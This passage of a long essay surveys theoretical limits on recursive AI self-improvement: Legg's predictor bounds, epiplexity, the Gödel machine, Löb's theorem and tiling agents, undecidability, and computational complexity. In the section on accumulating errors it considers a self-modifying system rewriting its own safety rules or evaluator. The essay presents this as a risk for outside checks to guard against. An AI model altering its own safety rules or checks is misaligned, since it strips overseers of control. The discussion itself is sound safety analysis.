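Shane Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program able to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. The program receives the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next symbol. It counts as able to predict a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg assumes that the program has unlimited time, memory and data, and he considers only sequences that some program can generate.

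The proof starts with a program that can defeat any predictor by running it to get its next guess, then writing the opposite. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the program writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's K is at most the predictor's K plus a constant.

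If a predictor learns every sequence with a K of up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a K greater than n. The predictor's own K must therefore be at least n minus a constant. Legg also shows that a predictor with a K only slightly above n is enough to learn all the sequences with a K of up to n.

Together with the bound on successors, this theorem limits what a closed loop can do. If the first program has a K of a billion bits, none of its first million successors can learn every sequence with a K much above a billion. The limit rises with log2 n, which eventually passes any level, but an increase of even 100 bits beyond the constant would take nearly 10^26 generations.

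So @atroyn's premise is right about a predictor that has to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, but not about particular sequences. Legg points out that a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very unusual. Legg proves that one short program can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and bases its guess on the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. Only sequences that are slower to generate can require a complex predictor. If the 100th symbol takes 2^100 steps, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second needs about 40,000 years to produce it, so no one is likely to need an AI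 to predict such a sequence.

The short predictor is also far too slow to use, since it has to run about 2^101 programs by the hundredth symbol. It shows that a simple predictor is enough for ordinary sequences if time is unlimited. A practical predictor needs a faster method, and finding one may take a lot of work.

Legg also proves a limit on what mathematics can establish about powerful predictors. Beyond some level of complexity, a consistent formal system that can express such claims cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to that level. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. If such a proof existed above the threshold, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find it and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a low K, which the theorem rules out. Legg concludes that people will eventually have to develop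 very general predictors mainly by experiment. A self-improving system would face the same restriction if it accepted only successors it could prove to be this powerful.

Legg notes that his main theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. However, the bound on a successor's complexity need not hold for these measures. That bound depends on describing the successor as "whatever the first program prints", which is a short description but may take years to carry out. If the measure includes that time, a successor can be much more complex than the program that built it.

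### Structure for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information that takes computing time into account. It begins with a puzzle about AlphaZero, which learned chess without using human games. A short program can contain the rules of chess and the learning method, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Measured by K, almost none of this information is new, because the short program already determines it.

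Their measure, epiplexity, depends on how much computing time an observer has. Any program that can predict some data within that time describes the data in two parts, the program itself and the extra bits needed to recover the data exactly from its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the whole description shortest. It represents the structure the observer can find, while the extra bits represent what still looks random. For a series of coin flips, the best program is very short, because it only has to give each side a probability of one half, and nearly all the information is in the extra bits. For 010101 and so on, both parts are short.

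Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a rule updates every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

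The programs that generated the three sets of data were almost identical in length, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. With rule 15, the models soon made the best possible predictions. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher.

A second experiment with rule 54 suggests that this structure lets a model predict the final row without working through every row in between. When computing power was limited, the best models predicted the final row directly, and their epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. They had probably learned to recognize patterns that travel along the row and to predict what happens when these collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the best models worked through the intermediate rows one at a time, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. These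 models had probably learned the rule itself, which is short but takes many steps to apply.

A closed loop can gain in the same way by doing work in advance. A program might spend a month working out the consequences of the information it already has and store the results in its successor. K would hardly be higher for the successor than for its parent, but the successor could answer in seconds questions that would have taken its parent weeks.

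Data can also become more useful without containing any new facts. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Starting with the position is harder because the model has to work out how the game might have reached it, and this order produced higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models trained on this order were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles.

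The mathematical results so far are weaker than these experiments might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can greatly increase information in their sense, but the increase in their proof is all random. The proof uses pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that expand a small random seed into a long string. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, no observer with a realistic amount of time can tell the string from coin flips, so it contains almost nothing to learn.

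They think a program's length probably sets no fixed limit on the epiplexity, or structure, of its output, but they have not proved this. They do prove, again under a cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get longer. The growth they can guarantee is only logarithmic, which they call very modest.

High epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task. Finzi and colleagues use formulas for how a model's errors fall as its size and training data increase to calculate that the epiplexity of a fixed dataset approaches a maximum as computing power grows. A closed loop could exceed that maximum by generating more data, but this would not help much if the new data resembled the output of rule 15 or rule 30.

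## Whether a system can verify that its successor is better

The strictest way for a self-improving system to judge a successor is to require a mathematical proof that the successor is better before adopting it. Theorems in logic limit what such proofs can establish. These theorems limit self-improvement only for a system that accepts nothing except proof, though some writers have concluded that they limit self-improvement in general.

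### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for self-improvement by proof is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005). The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and collects rewards, perhaps not very well. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the machine's software would be useful. The rewrite may change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

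The proofs start from axioms that the designers supply. Some describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what software the machine starts with, and what the designers know about its environment. Others give the rules of arithmetic and probability. The rest assign rewards and penalties to events and define the machine's utility, typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

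The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and gives shorter programs more time. If the programs use only two kinds of instruction, a program of three instructions gets 128 steps in the tenth round and a program of ten instructions gets one. The time each program gets doubles every round, so any program that can write a useful proof eventually has time to finish. The search takes longer than running that program alone, by a constant factor. For a program of 100 instructions, the factor is about 2^100, or 10^30.

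These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of the machine's memory, so the proof cannot contain an invalid step. Since the memory includes inputs from the environment, the machine can also use its observations in proofs about what to expect.

The machine rewrites itself only after it proves that making a particular rewrite at that moment has higher utility than carrying on as it is. Carrying on includes continuing to search, so the proof must account for any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 days left and receives one unit of reward a day. It finds a rewrite that would raise its reward to two units a day but delete the proof searcher. If it waited ten more days, it would find another that raises the reward to three units a day. Switching now would yield 2,000 units and waiting would yield 2,980, so the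 machine cannot prove that it should switch, provided its axioms are correct. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, switching now would be better, because the machine could use both rewrites and receive 2,990 units.

Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal, meaning that switching has higher utility than waiting, given the machine's axioms, utility function and way of searching. The new program need not be the best one possible. His theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, and a machine that starts from them may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

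If the machine finds no proof, it keeps its original software and continues searching. It has to ignore any improvement that its axioms are too weak to prove useful, or whose proof is too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because people could not do much without a proof either. But people constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but never proved, including almost every improvement in AI.

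### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, points out that a proof in favour of one rewrite must also cover all the later rewrites it affects. This makes the proof much harder to find, because the later rewrites will depend on proofs the machine has not yet seen, and the machine needs some reason to believe those proofs will be correct.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits what a system can prove about whether its successor is better. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. So T can show that its own proofs of S are trustworthy only if it can already prove S.

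The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, so it proves S. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". By assumption, T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Together these give "if T proves L, then S", which is L. So T proves L and, by the first step, also proves S.

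If S is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied the theorem to machines that build successors much like themselves, with similar goals. Suppose a machine acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and its successor would follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the machine must prove in T, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T already proves the action safe. A T that could prove it about every action would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

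The machine could still approve a successor by working out everything the successor would do and checking each action itself. But this defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor, which is to have it make decisions that the machine could not work out in advance.

### A chain of three machines

A machine can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Suppose three generations of machines control the valves in a chemical plant. The first reasons in a system called T2, the second in T1 and the third in T0. T0 contains arithmetic and the facts about the plant. T1 contains everything in T0, plus the axiom that any valve setting T0 proves safe is safe. T2 contains everything in T1, plus the same axiom about T1.

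The first machine reasons in T2, which has an axiom that T1 is right about valves, so it can approve a second machine that reasons in T1. Likewise, the second machine can approve a third that reasons in T0. The third has no such axiom about T0, so it cannot approve a fourth machine that also reasons in T0. It can only approve a machine that it can check case by case or one that reasons in a still weaker system.

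But the chain can be very long. The first machine could start with a billion of these extra axioms instead of two, and a short program could list them all. The weaker systems would also lose little that matters in ordinary work, since they mainly lack statements about the reliability of other systems. So the limit on the number of generations may be too distant to matter, even for a machine that follows these rules.

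The same problem affects the Gödel machine, which cannot prove in general that its own proofs are right. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, but finding proofs faster is useful only if acting on them is useful. The machine would need to show this for the particular rewrites it expected to find, or use a weaker standard of trust.

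### Ways round the obstacle

One proposal, parametric polymorphism, replaces the countdown with an unspecified number, κ. Each machine proves only that things will stay safe for κ more steps, and its proof must not depend on the value of κ. Every generation can then reason in the same system. According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent "can always tile", meaning it can always approve a successor of its own kind. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers an unknown finite number of steps rather than the whole future.

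Another proposal is to use paraconsistent logic. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a system that asserts its own reliability and becomes inconsistent is useless. Paraconsistent logic blocks that inference, so a system can assert its own reliability and still be useful even if it contains some contradictions. But a machine might then prove both that an action will achieve its goal and that it will not. *Tiling Agents* is a post that takes this approach, and in its discussion the author agrees that the machines need an extra rule to stop them from taking actions they can prove will fail.

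A third approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose whatever gives the best result on average, by their own probability estimates. An agent that chooses its entire plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But such an agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust, because it settles everything in a single calculation.

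Demski and colleagues have to assume that the decisions of an agent that makes them one at a time will fit together. This fails in their example of an agent that chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red and receive $5 instead of $10. They call the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable", and replace it with narrower ones. Their results concern whether an agent will want to stay as it is, but a self-improving system must also recognize which changes are better.

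The simplest way around the obstacle is to build a machine that runs any successor whose actions pass a fixed proof checker, without requiring the machine to prove that the checker is reliable. Mathematicians do much the same when they use arithmetic without first proving it consistent. However, the machine can then never replace the checker or its axioms, and an error in either will affect every generation.

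### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows what could go wrong if a machine could trust its successors completely. A machine has to make sure that it or a later version presses a button, but it doesn't matter when. A new version takes over each day, and every version presses the button unless it has a proof that a later one will. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

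Each version has "proved" something false. The complete trust that Löb's theorem rules out would therefore have been a mistake in this case.

Yampolskiy lists the procrastination paradox among the obstacles to self-improvement, since a system might postpone a useful change to itself forever. This can happen only if delay loses nothing. If there is a deadline, the last version before it cannot wait. If each day's delay loses a little value, making the change today is better than making it tomorrow. Most improvements are worth more the earlier they come, and the Gödel machine takes this into account because its utility adds up rewards over its lifetime.

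Schmidhuber also considers a version of the machine that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is no worse than waiting. That would break a tie between changing now and making the same change later, but it would also let the machine make changes that bring no benefit.

### All programs and particular programs

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose some program, H, could. We could then write another program that uses H to predict whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite. H would be wrong about this program, so H cannot exist.

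Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what a program does. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Sorting lists correctly is one such property. For any program P, one could write a program Q that first runs P and then sorts a list. Q sorts correctly only if P stops, so a perfect test for sorting would also solve the halting problem.

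Yampolskiy argues that Rice's theorem would limit an AI searching through possible programs for a more intelligent one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the theorem to prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given standard of performance.

Both theorems concern a single procedure that has to be right about all programs. For particular programs the answer is often obvious. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 and prints the total will stop. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that if a halting checker may answer "don't know", one can write a series of checkers that each settle more cases than the last.

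A self-improving system writes its own successors, so it can also avoid programs that are hard to analyse. For example, a program is certain to stop if every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. But the system could not use good programs that break this rule, or any improvement that the checker could not verify. It might therefore run out of improvements it can verify long before further improvement becomes impossible.

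The question becomes decidable with a time limit. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that many steps. Zhang and colleagues use such a limit to avoid Rice's theorem, and Schmidhuber makes a related point about the Gödel machine. The theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, but a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events. A decidable question may still take far too long to answer by brute force. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying all of them at a billion a second would take about 585 years, though a short proof might cover them all.

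### Whether a mind can understand itself

Yampolskiy also suggests that a system capable of improving itself may have to be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and people have access to their DNA but do not know how it produces their intelligence. He adds that a system might understand itself at first but lose this ability as it grew more complex.

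Programs can print their own source code. This answers one form of the objection, which is that a program cannot contain a complete description of itself because the description would need to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. A self-printing program contains a piece of text with a gap in it and an instruction to print the text with a copy of the same text in the gap. The output is the whole program. Schmidhuber relies on this fact to give the Gödel machine axioms about its own software.

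To improve itself, a system needs to know only some facts about its behaviour. For example, it can prove that a faster subroutine gives the same answers as the old one without simulating anything else. Yampolskiy objects that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the results. That would be a problem for an exact simulation of everything in memory, but the proof does not require one. It also does not require the system to predict everything it will do, which in general takes at least as long as doing it.

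Improvement does not always require understanding. Nobody can fully explain how the weights of a large neural network produce its answers, yet researchers have repeatedly improved such networks by changing the training and testing the results. They can also test a change to a program much faster than anyone could study the effects of a change to human DNA.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different version of the objection, an "introspection threshold". They take the idea from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues claim informally that an AI's improvements will stall or reverse if it cannot model itself well enough. Their narrower formal conjecture is that, in their model, a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with a working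 program, an internal description of that program, and an interpreter that can read the description. They add that having these three parts does not guarantee better performance.

They prove that the structure is necessary for what they call complete directed self-modification, the ability to write any content into any part of one's own code while leaving the rest unchanged. The proof assumes that the system receives no copy of its code from outside and that it computes its own changes, which excludes random mutations and edits by people. The main step is to consider an edit that changes nothing. The successor must then be identical to the system, so the system must be able to write out its entire code.

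That step relies on the model's convention that each program writes out its successor in full. A program can instead change one line of itself in place without reading the rest. The first assumption is also easy to avoid in practice, because an ordinary program can read its source code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a program does not need the special structure, but they say it depends on outside support.

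They also prove that a system with the structure can reach any program through a series of modifications. The system in this proof accepts every change and works through the possibilities in order, so the result does not show whether it would recognize an improvement. They review the evidence on current language models, find only partial and unreliable self-knowledge, and conclude that nobody has shown that these models have crossed the threshold. But a system can improve without being able to rewrite every part of itself, so failing to cross the threshold would not show that its improvement has a limit.

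### Testing a more capable successor

Yampolskiy also objects that a system would have to test intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do in general. He cites Hugo de Garis's related worry that when a self-improving system changes its top-level control structures, no higher level exists to judge whether the change is good.

For some tasks, such as factoring a large number, checking an answer takes much less ability than finding it. A proof may take years to discover, but a simple program can check each step. In chess, someone who knows only the rules can tell which of two programs wins a match, even if both play far better than any person. The same method works for a system's top-level structure, since the system can be run with the old structure and the new one and the results compared. It works less well when results take years to appear or nobody agrees on what a good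 result is, as with choosing a research direction.

Practical systems rely on empirical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, measures each change on benchmark tasks, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof that the change was an improvement.

Test results are always uncertain, and small gains are the hardest to detect. Suppose the old version solves 50% of a large set of tasks and the new one solves 52%. If each version attempts 5,000 randomly chosen tasks, the measured difference will typically be off by about one percentage point, so a true gain of two points will usually show up. Detecting a one-point gain equally well takes 20,000 tasks per version, because halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed. If a system has diminishing returns, its improvements will therefore become harder to detect as well as harder to make.

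Rare failures also take many tests to find. If a program passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries. Reaching the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tests without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble the work the successor will do.

### Errors that build up

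Yampolskiy worries that small errors could accumulate over generations, like harmful mutations. An error that does no damage at first is hard to notice, and later errors may build on it until the system breaks down or begins to misjudge its successors.

If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error that nobody detects, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one is about 37%. For 1,000 generations, it is about 1 in 23,000. But if the chance of such an error is one in a million per generation, the chance of getting through 1,000 generations without one is 99.9%.

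An endless series of successors can also be fairly safe if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the chance of a serious error is 1% in the first generation and halves in each later one. The total risk is then at most 2%, however many generations follow. As long as the gains stay the same size, halving the chance of approving a bad successor takes only a roughly fixed number of extra tests. If the gains shrink, the number of tests needed rises much faster.

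A system can also keep its old versions and return to one when it discovers a problem. This protects it only while its evaluator works. A damaged evaluator might approve worse and worse successors without detecting a problem, which is a reason to keep some tests where the system cannot change them. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about safety rules. In their model, a system can eventually rewrite any rule in its own code, so only something outside the system can guarantee that the rule stays in force.

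Proof does not remove this danger, because a proof is only as reliable as its axioms and the program that checks it. Löb's theorem and the lack of proofs for some real improvements restrict only systems that require proof. A system that relies on tests can keep improving without proofs, but with some risk of error, and it needs more and more tests if its gains keep shrinking.

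## Limits set by the problems themselves

Even a system that judged every successor correctly would stop improving at a task once no program could do the task better. It might have found a perfect solution, or the task might include cases that no program can solve, or depend on information that nobody can obtain. On other tasks a better program is always possible, but the resources needed to solve harder cases rise so steeply that progress becomes very slow.

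### Perfect play, undecidable questions and missing information

A program that plays checkers perfectly never loses, so it can't get better at avoiding losses. It could still learn to win more often against people by steering them into positions where they tend to make mistakes. Chess also has a perfect strategy, because it has a finite number of positions, but nobody knows what that strategy is or how far the best programs fall short of it. Even if every game and practical task had such a limit, pure mathematics would still supply problems of any difficulty, as Yampolskiy notes.

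Some problems, such as deciding whether a given program will ever stop, have no general solution. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses the similar problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof, and contrasts it with testing whether a number is prime, which a program can always do.

A system can still answer more and more questions about whether particular programs stop, without limit. If it runs all programs side by side, it will eventually discover every one that stops, but waiting can never show that a program will run forever. A system can prove that many programs run forever. But if it makes no mistakes and receives nothing from outside, there will always be some that neither it nor any of its successors ever recognizes.

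Missing information sets a separate limit. Nobody can use a fair coin's past tosses to predict the next one correctly more than half the time on average. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version of this. If two situations look exactly alike to a system but require different answers, no rule can give the right answer in both. Thinking longer does not help, because the system will work out the same things from identical observations. A new observation that differs between the two situations can remove the limit. For instance, someone who films a coin in the air may be able to predict how it will land.

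In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by ten days, and a million times as precisely by twenty. Forecasts could be extended without limit, but each extra day would require twice the precision. The real atmosphere may have a fixed limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each halving of the error gains less time than the one before, and no forecast can reach beyond a few weeks.

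### Problems whose cost explodes

Suppose a system has n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and has to find a setting that meets every condition. There are 2^n possible settings, so trying them all takes twice as long for each switch added. A thousandfold increase in computing power allows only about ten more switches, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the cost grew as n² instead, the same increase would raise the solvable size about 32-fold, because the square root of 1,000 is about 31.6. For a system that can now solve problems of size 50, the effect of more computing power would be:

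| Cost of a problem of size n | With 1,000 times the computing power | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| n² | about 1,580 | 50,000 |
| n³ | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2^n | about 60 | about 70 |

If the computation a problem requires grows exponentially with its size, there is a maximum solvable size only when computing power and time are limited. A self-improving system whose speed doubled every generation could handle one more switch each generation, forever.

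Yampolskiy argues that if such problems are as hard as they seem, better solutions will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. But one algorithm can be far better than another even if both take exponential time. One of the fastest known methods for the switch problem takes about 1.308^n steps, ignoring smaller factors. With 2^50 steps available, trying every setting works for up to 50 switches, while this method works for about 129. Switching to the better algorithm therefore adds far more switches than using a computer a thousand times faster would. Many researchers conjecture that better algorithms cannot bring the 1.308 arbitrarily close to 1. If they are right, these gains have a limit too.

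Solving a smaller problem first may also help less than expected. Yampolskiy cites proofs that, for some problems, knowing the best solution to one case does not make it easy to find the best solution to a slightly different case. Even with the shortest route through 50 cities, finding the shortest route through 51 can still be hard, but the old route is a good starting point for finding a fairly short route through all 51.

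Much of this depends on the conjecture that two classes of problems, P and NP, are different. A problem is in P if some program solves it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, as it can with a setting of the switches. Most researchers believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The switch problem can be solved in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n if P and NP are the same, but not if they are different. Even if they are different, the number of steps might still grow more slowly than any exponential.

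Some limits do have proofs. The halting problem is undecidable, and perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes exponential time. The chess result does not apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board.

A proof that P and NP differ would apply only to the worst cases. Engineers routinely solve switch problems with hundreds of thousands of switches when they check chip designs, because those problems have structure that a program can use. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, so they have to make a stronger assumption than that P and NP differ.

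Approximate answers may be much easier to find, though not always. If each condition in the switch problem rules out one of the eight possible settings of its three switches, a random setting meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. In another worst-case result, Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no method whose running time grows as a power of n can guarantee to beat seven eighths by any fixed margin, even when some setting meets every condition.

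Lu's experiments show how much can depend on whether every answer has to be right. A learner queried a teacher until it could do without the teacher. In one set of 600 trials, 99% of the inputs came from a limited part of the possible range. In about 91% of the trials, the learner established that its error rate was at most 2%. When it had to be certain of every answer and could learn only from the inputs it happened to receive, it succeeded in about 5% of the trials. But it succeeded in every trial when it could instead choose its questions using a description of the whole range.

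A self-improving system needs to find a better design, which may be much easier than finding the best one. Nobody has shown that finding better AI designs is hard in the sense of these theorems.

### Whether every task has a best program

If a task has a best program, a self-improving system that finds it cannot improve further at that task. Yampolskiy predicts that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will converge on the same design. He expects them to shorten their code to gain speed until they reach the smallest program with the greatest possible ability. He allows for exceptions, such as systems specialized for different environments. However, short programs are often slow, so a system might have to lengthen its code to run faster.

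Some tasks have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable functions (those that some program can compute), every program can be replaced by a vastly faster one. For one such function, the replacement takes at most the logarithm of the original number of steps, so if the first program takes 2^1000 steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The second program can be replaced in the same way, and so on forever. These functions are artificial, and every program for them is extremely slow on large inputs, because its number of steps must be large enough to allow repeated logarithms.

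Each replacement is faster only on inputs above a certain size, and that size may grow with each new program. The number of steps that can be saved on any single input is limited. Blum also proved that no fixed procedure can turn every program for a function into one that is much faster on all sufficiently large inputs. A closed loop is a fixed procedure even if it rewrites all of its code, so it cannot reliably find these replacements.

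Suppose a closed loop nevertheless produced an endless series of correct, ever faster programs for one of Blum's functions. A single program written at the start could generate the series, run its members side by side and return the first answer. On large inputs, this program would be slower than any given member by at most a constant factor. By Blum's theorem, a vastly faster program than this one would also exist. The loop could therefore improve forever and still miss programs much faster than any it produced.

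For another large class of tasks, it is easy to write a program that is nearly the best in one sense. Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, works for any problem where a program can check proposed solutions. Like the Gödel machine's proof searcher, it runs all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It stops when one produces a correct solution. If the best program is k bits long, universal search takes about 2^k times as many steps as that program, plus the time for checking.

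Universal search is slower than the best program for a problem by a factor that does not depend on the problem's size. Researchers usually compare algorithms by how fast their running time grows with problem size and ignore constant factors, so universal search counts as optimal when solutions are quick to check. Yampolskiy points out that the constants can change which algorithm is faster in practice. If the best program for a problem is 200 bits long, the factor is about 10^60. A system that started with universal search could therefore become 10^60 times as fast even if its running time still grew at the same rate.

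Marcus Hutter extended this idea in 2002 to any precisely specified function, even one whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm spends part of its time looking for proofs that a program computes the function and finishes within a stated number of steps. It spends most of the rest running the program with the best proven time limit. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times the best proven limit, if the limits are easy to calculate. It also has a fixed delay, which roughly doubles with each additional bit in the proof it needs. A proof of 1,000 bits could take more than 2^1000 steps to find, so the algorithm is useless in practice.

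Hutter's guarantee is compatible with Blum's theorem because it covers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven time limit. For a function that can be sped up forever, some of the faster programs must lack either a proof of correctness or a tight enough proven time limit.

### Approximating an ideal predictor

Hall explains that Solomonoff induction can find every regularity in any string of symbols only because no computer can carry it out. Legg proved that any predictor a program can carry out fails on some regular sequence. Because computers can only approximate Solomonoff induction, Hall infers that no impossibility theorem sets a fixed level at which learning must stop.

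A program can approximate the ideal predictor by running all programs up to a certain length for a certain time and basing its predictions on those that match the data. Raising both limits brings it closer to the ideal in the long run. But the number of programs doubles with each bit of length, so raising the length limit from 100 bits to 110 multiplies the work by about a thousand. A fixed computer with a deadline can run only a finite number of different predictors, so on any fixed test at least one of them scores highest.

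The program also cannot determine in general how close it is to the ideal. Lu discusses processes that eventually settle on the right answer but give no sign of when they have done so. For example, a system might guess that a program will run forever and change its guess if the program stops. Each guess would change at most once and end up correct. But while a program was still running, nobody could tell from the guess alone whether it was final.

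Hall's conclusion is therefore too broad. No program can match the ideal, so none can run out of room to improve by matching it. A particular kind of learner can still have a ceiling, such as the one Legg's theorem sets for predictors in a closed loop.

### Levels of computation

Some arguments for a ceiling compare the kinds of question that people and machines could answer with unlimited time. They classify these questions using the arithmetical hierarchy, which, as *Hypercomputation* explains, sorts statements about whole numbers into levels. A statement at the first level, Σ1, has the form "there is a number x with this property", where a program can check the property. "This program stops" is an example, because it means that the program has stopped after some number of steps. A statement at the second level, Σ2, has the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, x and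 y have this property", where a program can again check the property. "This program stops on only finitely many inputs" is an example, because it means that there is a number above which no input makes the program stop. Even a program given the answer to every Σ1 question could not answer every Σ2 question.

Wiedermann's *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?* assumes that thinking is a form of computation and argues that some cognitive systems could in principle compute more than any ordinary program. Such systems change over time in ways that no single program determines. One example is a series of machines in which the nth machine stores one bit recording whether the nth program stops. Each machine is very simple, but no program could produce the whole series.

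In later work summarized by Yampolskiy, Wiedermann argues that cognitive systems form an infinite hierarchy and that human-level intelligence lies no higher than level Σ2. Going higher would require information that no program can compute. He therefore expects future machines to solve the problems people can solve, much faster and more reliably, but within the same limits of computation.

This upper bound is far above anything people can do. Σ2 includes the halting problem, which nobody can solve in general. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) notes that the usual comparison between people and universal computers assumes the person has unlimited resources. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a formal model in which people can compute much less in practice. An AI could therefore stay well below Σ2 and still solve many problems that no person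 could.

Lu proves that a system cannot reach a higher level of computation by modifying itself. This holds even if the system can rewrite any part of itself, including the parts that make and judge improvements, because a single program can imitate the entire process by treating the system's code as data and carrying out each change in turn. If the process ends with the right answer to every question of some kind, that program can answer those questions too.

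The theorem assumes that the answers are exact, that a program can carry out every change, and that the system gets no new outside source of information. Under these assumptions, a system that starts as an ordinary program can never solve the halting problem. A finite set of training data would not change this, because a program could contain all of it. Wiedermann's systems can do more only because he does not require a program to determine every change.

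Chen and colleagues, who cite Lu's work under an earlier title, draw the stronger conclusion that internal revision cannot produce the qualitative jump assumed in accounts of recursive self-improvement. They say the result supports claims of recursive but not unbounded improvement. In the current version, Lu says that the theorem sets no limit on practical improvement. In one of Lu's examples, a system works out answers slowly and stores them in a table. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows forever, although the system stays at the same level of computation.

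These levels ignore running time and memory, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require machines that can solve the halting problem.

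## Systems that learn from their own output or rewrite their own code

A model can train on text, code or games it produced itself, and a program can edit the code around a model without changing the model's weights. Researchers have tried both methods, and some have argued that each must reach a limit. The argument about training relies on a theorem about information, and it is much weaker when a reliable check can separate the model's good outputs from its bad ones. The argument about editing code depends partly on how people score the results.

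### A model that knows the world only through its predecessor

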